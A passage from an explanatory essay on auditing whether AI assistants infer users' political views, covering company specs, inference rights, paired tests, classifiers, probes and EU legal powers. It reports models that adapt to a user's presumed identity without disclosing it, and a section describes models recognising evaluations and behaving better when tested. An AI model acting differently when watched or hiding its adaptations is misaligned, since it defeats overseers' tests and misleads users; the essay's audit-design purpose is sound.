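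That version also contained commitments called red-line principles, which Mowshowitz says are unchanged. Under one of them, personalisation may never override any rule above the lowest level, the "guidelines". Guidelines are defaults that a user's history can override without the user saying anything. How well the Spec protects the man from a slanted answer therefore depends on whether OpenAI treats political neutrality as a guideline or as something stronger.

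The 2026 revision, as quoted by Mowshowitz, adds a more general warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI is concerned that a model might replace the user's judgement with its own prediction. An assistant that gives a man conservative news because it predicts he would like it comes close to doing this, even if the prediction is right.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a different approach and relies more on character and judgement than on specific rules. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and keep its own opinions to itself. It should also be wary of influencing people in ways it would not be comfortable disclosing. That last principle can be used to test the news request. "I chose these because people who drive trucks tend to vote Republican" would be awkward to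 tell a customer, which is a good sign that the assistant should have asked him instead.

Google's published approach to Gemini also calls for several points of view on political subjects unless the user requests a particular one. A strict reading would rule out slanting the list toward the man's inferred politics, since he didn't request a particular point of view.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, not how the models actually behave. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

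### A right to reasonable inferences

If an assistant does infer political opinions, the law could still protect users by requiring the provider to justify the inferences. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed this approach in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that data protection law gives people far more control over the data they provide than over what companies infer from it, although the inferences often do more harm.

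Their right would apply to "high-risk" inferences, which invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, are hard to verify, and are used for important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could then challenge the inference as unreasonable.

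The proposal suits a hidden guess about politics better than the existing right to correct errors does. To use the existing right, the man would have to prove that he is not a conservative, which would mean disclosing his politics. Under the proposal, he could object that a truck and a church supper are a poor basis for choosing his news, whatever his views are.

Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal fits an assistant less well in other respects. They had in mind decisions such as loans and jobs, and a provider would argue that a list of newspapers is not an important decision. That is true of a single list, but millions of slanted lists before an election might be important. An assistant also makes many small inferences in every chat, and no company could write a justification for each. It could justify a general practice, such as letting inferred politics influence news recommendations. It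 would then have to show how accurate the guesses are for ordinary users rather than for partisans on forums, and why the assistant couldn't have asked the user instead.

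## How refraining could be checked

A company may announce that its assistant no longer lets guesses about users' politics affect its answers. A user cannot confirm this from his own chats or by asking the assistant. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier research in which models adapted to a user's presumed identity but did not disclose this when asked.

A check on political inference has to keep the question the same and vary the user. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic have published vary the question instead. According to Timoneda, OpenAI writes about 500 prompts in five versions with different political slants and grades the answers for bias, while Anthropic asks its models for opposing positions on paired prompts.

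### Reading the stored notes

The simplest check is to read what the provider has saved, as Dash and colleagues did with data that ChatGPT users requested and donated. A note that reads "leans conservative" is direct evidence of a stored inference if the user never said so.

A copy without such notes proves much less, because a model can infer a user's political opinions afresh from old chats without storing a note. An auditor can test whether a copy is complete by asking the assistant to remember a harmless fact, such as the name of a cat, and then requesting the data. If the name is missing from the copy, other data may be missing too. Even a complete copy does not show whether the assistant's answers changed.

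### Comparing answers to two users

A paired test compares a model's answers to two users who differ only in their political cues. Anyone with two accounts can run a simple one. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) ran a much more controlled version on six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections.

For each question, the model could search a fixed set of ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that spread a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar gave the model either no memory of the user or one short memory, and repeated every combination ten times, for 3,000 trials. Each trial with a memory had a matching trial without one, in which the same model got the same question and the articles in the same order.

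Hagar then looked at the first three articles the model cited, subtracted the left-leaning ones from the right-leaning ones and divided by the number cited. Two right-leaning articles and one left-leaning one give +0.33. These are the average changes compared with no memory:

| What the memory said about the user | Change in balance |
|---|---|
| Identifies as a Republican | +0.125 |
| Distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about election integrity | +0.123 |
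| Identifies as a Democrat | −0.035 (not significant) |
| Works as a college professor | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Works as a real estate broker | −0.03 (not significant) |

To test significance, Hagar randomly swapped the labels "memory" and "no memory" within pairs 100,000 times and checked how often the swaps produced a difference as large as the observed one.

Of the cues here, occupation is the most like a truck or a church supper, because American professors mostly vote Democratic and real estate brokers are among the most Republican occupations. The result for brokers is fairly reassuring, since its 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.01 allows almost no shift to the right. But one job is a weak cue compared with two years of chats, and the measure covers only which sources a model cites, not what it writes about them.

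Hagar also included a memory unrelated to elections, that the user keeps a houseplant. This placebo shows whether any memory at all changes the answers. The Democratic user's shift to the left was significant compared with the houseplant memory (−0.05) but not compared with no memory. An auditor who chooses the baseline after seeing the results could therefore report either outcome.

A pass for one model is little evidence that another would pass, because the models differed a good deal. The memory about distrusting the media raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited the misleading article from 24% to 54%, while OpenAI's three models never cited one.

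If a model passed such a test, that would also not show that the product people use refrains from inferring their political opinions. Hagar ran the models inside openly available software to control every input, and did not try to reproduce ChatGPT or the Claude app. Timoneda tested the closed models through their developers' programming interfaces. Someone has to repeat such tests on ordinary accounts with memory switched on, where outsiders can see only part of what the model receives.

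### What a classifier's score means

An auditor who measures only cited sources will miss a slant in tone or in the order of arguments. A more general method is to train a classifier to predict from the answer alone which of two users asked the question. Its accuracy gives some indication of how much the answers differ overall.

The standard measure of that difference is total variation. Let P be the distribution of answers to a conservative persona (an invented user) and Q the distribution of answers to a liberal one. Then

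TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)|

where A can be any set of possible answers. Total variation is 0 if both personas get every answer equally often, and 1 if they never get the same answer. When there are only a few kinds of answer, it equals half the sum of the differences in their probabilities. Suppose an assistant recommends news sources as follows:

| List of sources | Conservative persona | Liberal persona |
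|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 50% |
| Mostly right-leaning | 40% | 10% |
| Mostly left-leaning | 10% | 40% |

TV = ½ × (0 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.30

The best possible classifier guesses "conservative" for a right-leaning list and "liberal" for a left-leaning one, and picks one of the two at random for a balanced list. It is right 40% + 25% = 65% of the time for either persona.

The link between the two numbers holds in general. Let A be the set of answers for which a classifier guesses "conservative". If each persona is equally likely to have asked, the classifier's true accuracy is

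a = ½ × P(A) + ½ × (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ × (P(A) − Q(A))

Since P(A) − Q(A) cannot exceed the total variation, it follows that

TV(P, Q) ≥ 2a − 1

*Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) uses the same bound to check how closely artificial data resemble real data.

Suppose the classifier judges 400 answers, half from each persona, and gets 260 right. Its accuracy is 65%, so the estimated bound is 0.30. The 95% interval is 0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 400), or about 60% to 70%, which puts the bound between roughly 0.2 and 0.4. The auditor can be fairly confident that the two distributions differ by at least 0.2.

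This works only if the classifier was not trained on any of the 400 answers, because it could have memorised those it was trained on. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to road tests of self-driving cars. It also repeats the training several times, because separate runs can produce classifiers of different quality.

A classifier that scores 200 out of 400 gives a lower bound of 0 on the difference between the answers the two personas get. That bound holds for any two distributions, so it does not show that the assistant treats the personas alike. A classifier that only counts words, for instance, cannot detect that the assistant lists the same newspapers in a different order for conservatives, though a better one might. The result also covers only the prompts in the test. An assistant could treat both personas alike when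 they ask about news and differently when they ask about taxes.

Even for that classifier and those prompts, the interval runs from about 45% to 55%. Narrowing the margin from five percentage points to one would take about 9,600 answers.

Total variation also doesn't show whether a difference is political or which side it favours. Someone has to grade the answers to find that out, and auditors usually give most of this work to another language model, which may have a slant of its own. Prediction-powered inference corrects for errors in the model's grades by using a small sample that people have also graded. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) applies it to test whether models answer factual questions about candidates differently depending on the user's presumed beliefs. In the simplest version, suppose the grading model marks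 20% of 5,000 answers as slanted. People also grade 200 of those answers and mark 14% as slanted, while the model marks 20% of the same 200. The auditor subtracts the six-point gap from the model's overall figure and reports 14%.

### Separating politics from topics

The man with the horse trailer may get an answer that mentions horses. If his liberal counterpart has been asking about a folding bicycle, a classifier could use those words alone to tell the two users apart with 65% accuracy, even if the answers did not differ politically.

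The auditor can reduce the problem by asking both users the same final question, on a subject unrelated to their cues, and by deleting words that echo the earlier chat. The auditor can also test placebo pairs, users whose hobbies differ as much but are not associated with any party. If the classifier scores 65% on the political pairs and 62% on the placebo pairs, most of the difference it detects probably comes from the topics.

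Another option is to train the classifier only on answers to users who named their party and test it on answers to users who gave indirect cues. The training answers don't mention horses or bicycles, so the classifier has to rely on whatever else distinguishes answers to Republicans from answers to Democrats. The classifier would miss any slant that appears only with indirect cues.

An auditor could also test every combination of lifestyle cue and stated party, as Fu and colleagues did with group profiles and opinions. One Republican and one Democrat would both own trucks and run church suppers, and another Republican and Democrat would both ride folding bicycles. If the truck-owning Democrat gets the same slant as the truck-owning Republican, the model is following the stereotype and ignoring the party he stated.

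### Models that recognise a test

When a user asks a political question and reveals nothing about themselves, models tend to treat the user as a researcher, so the answers are not a neutral baseline. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that audits vary the asker's identity systematically and report how much the answers change. Comparing two personas with each other is safer than comparing either with a user who reveals nothing.

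A harder problem arises if a model recognises the whole exercise as a test and behaves better than usual. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark whose contributors include British government researchers, warns that this can invalidate the measurement. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes of the models' internal activations could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, British government testers found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

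Models that recognise a test do not always change their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, and another in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as before. This research deals mostly with safety tests, so it may not apply to political answers. But a script in which a user states a view on abortion and then asks about abortion three times looks like a test.

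Real chat histories from volunteers are harder to recognise as a test, at least until the auditor adds a question. The provider can go further and compare answers during normal use, with memory randomly switched off for some consenting users. It can also adjust the model's internal numbers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then changed those numbers so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator once declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A regulator should likewise be willing to report that a test was inconclusive.

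### Looking inside the model

A probe can show that a model encodes users' political opinions, but if the model is closed, only the provider or someone with the provider's permission can train the probe.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also used a method that needs no training. They added the words "I think the race of this user is" to a conversation and measured the model's surprisal at each possible next word. The surprisal of a word with probability p is −ln p. An auditor could replace "race" with "party". If the model gave "Republican" a probability of 0.6 and "Democratic" 0.2, the surprisals would be 0.51 and 1.61, and the lower number would indicate the model's more likely answer.

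Neither method shows that the model uses the trait. A negative probe result is also weak evidence that the trait is absent, because it may be encoded in another layer or in a form the probe cannot detect.

To test whether a model uses a trait, an auditor has to remove or alter the trait and observe the output. If the man's news list becomes more balanced when the auditor removes the political direction, but doesn't change when the auditor removes an unrelated direction of the same size, the model was probably using his politics. If removing the political direction doesn't change the list, the model may not have been using his politics, or it may have a second copy of that information that the auditor missed.

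Suppose a model computes two numbers per user. For Republicans the pair is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often, and for Democrats it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often. Any weighted sum of the two numbers then has the same average for both parties, so a method that removes linear directions would remove nothing. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every Republican and −1 for every Democrat.

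*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the resulting choice between linear and nonlinear methods of removing a trait. Linear methods come with proofs, but a nonlinear probe can still readily recover the trait. Existing nonlinear methods remove more in practice but offer limited guarantees, so the trait may be gone or only harder to find. The paper proposes a nonlinear method with guarantees that hold under stated conditions on the population. Its examples include removing gender from the representations of an older language model, a much smaller task than removing politics from a chat assistant.

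Outsiders can intervene more crudely by deleting the message about the church supper, or switching off memory, and asking the question again. This shows whether the message or the memory affected the answer, but not whether the model used it to infer the user's politics.

### Code, logs and advertising menus

Code shows what a system can do, but outsiders cannot confirm that published code is the code a company runs. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's published code, about 615,000 lines, back from the finished timeline to the parts that produce it. They found 13 points where running code depended on something X had not released, such as a model, a list of labels or a setting. They also found old code that nothing calls any more, which an auditor could easily mistake for a working feature.

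Bekavac and Mayer would need internal records, including the label's error rates and a sample of stored labels, to determine what X does with its political label for posts. The equivalent for an assistant is a log of everything the software sends to the model, including notes and passages from old chats. Hagar's software records this for every trial. A commercial provider could produce the same log for a test account. The log would show exactly which cues the model received, but not what the model inferred from them.

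Advertising menus are easier to inspect, since anyone who opens an advertiser's account can see which audiences a company sells. A menu without political categories is a good sign, but the system that picks each user's advertisements may still rely on political patterns that no advertiser selected.

### The auditor's own political data

To find out whether an assistant treats conservatives differently, an auditor must know who is conservative. A list of real people's political opinions falls under Article 9, so a careless auditor could commit the same violation that the audit is meant to detect.

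Testing with synthetic personas infringes no one's rights, because the users are invented. It also lets the auditor control every cue. However, Neplenbroek and colleagues point out that a language model adds stereotypes when it writes the invented conversations, so they used fixed templates. A stereotyped persona, such as a churchgoer who owns a truck and a gun, may be easier to classify than a real voter.

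Public figures are another source of labels. A member of parliament has manifestly made her party public, so an auditor can use it as a label. But a test on politicians' posts would reveal little about how a model treats people who ask about trailers.

Volunteers provide the most realistic evidence. Each can say which party they support, give explicit consent to the test and donate their chat history, and the auditor can delete the party labels afterwards. People who agree to this probably differ from those who refuse, and their chats will mention relatives and friends who haven't consented. The auditor should remove those passages, or have the volunteers run the test on their own accounts and hand over only the answers to the test questions.

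Article 9 also has an exception for scientific research, which needs a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards. The exception may help a university more than a campaign group. Testers could sensibly run most of the test with personas and use a smaller group of volunteers to check that the personas behave like real people.

### Powers to obtain the evidence

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles users to a copy of their data and, for certain automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment, although the information she later received suggested her credit was very good.

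The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain to what extent different data would have changed the result. A paired test measures much the same thing. If the company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides what the person may see.

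This right to an explanation covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a contract has qualified, but giving a user a slanted list of newspapers probably would not. The right to a copy has no such limit, so it covers a saved guess about a user's political party.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and gives large-scale use of special category data as an example. The company must describe the processing, assess the risks and set out its safeguards. It need not publish the result, but a regulator can ask for it. The omission of political inference from an assessment would be informative, as a similar omission was at Austrian Post, whose staff had not examined Article 9 at all.

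Data protection authorities have the strongest powers. Under Article 58, they can order a company to provide any information they need, and they can carry out audits and obtain access to personal data, premises and equipment. An order to hand over internal test results fits the article's wording well, although it doesn't mention probes or paired tests. A company that refuses access risks a fine.

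The Digital Services Act adds powers over the largest services. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot designated under the Act (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had a reported 159 million (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include assessing systemic risks (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

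Designated services must also undergo independent audits. Regulators can require them to explain how their recommender systems work, and approved researchers can request non-public data to study systemic risks, including risks to elections and civic debate. Slanted answers before an election would seem to be such a risk. A researcher would still have to persuade the authorities that the study needs internal logs, and these powers apply only to assistants the Commission has designated.

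### A protocol for a regulator

A data protection authority could combine these methods in five steps.

1. Ask the provider to state precisely what its assistant refrains from (storing political inferences, using them in answers, or passing them on) and to hand over its impact assessment and any internal tests. Then fix the questions, the classifier and the rule for failure in writing, without showing them to the provider.

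2. Open 20 ordinary accounts with memory switched on, ten with conservative cues and ten with liberal ones, and build up several weeks of chats that never mention politics. Open another 20 as placebo accounts, in two groups that differ in hobbies but not in politics.

3. Ask every account the same 40 questions on news, taxes, schools and other subjects. Train one classifier on the political accounts' answers to 20 of the questions and another on the placebo accounts' answers, and test each on the other 20, which gives 400 test answers per set. If the political accounts score 65% and the placebo accounts 52%, the gap is 13 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 20. The true interval is somewhat wider, because answers from one account share a history. Have people read a sample to see whether the difference is political.

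4. Request copies of the data for all 40 accounts, and compare them with the provider's logs of what the model received. Repeat the questions with a group of consenting volunteers, to check that the result does not depend on the invented users.

5. If a gap appears, order the provider to find its source by removing the memory, then the old chats, then the internal political direction, and measuring the answers again each time. If no gap appears, record which version and which questions the result covers, and repeat the test after major updates, since Grok's treatment of liberal users changed between two releases.

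The law sets no permitted level of total variation, so the authority would have to choose one and defend it. A gap that remains after the placebo comparison and the volunteers' chats should be enough to require an explanation from the provider, because under the GDPR the controller must be able to demonstrate compliance.
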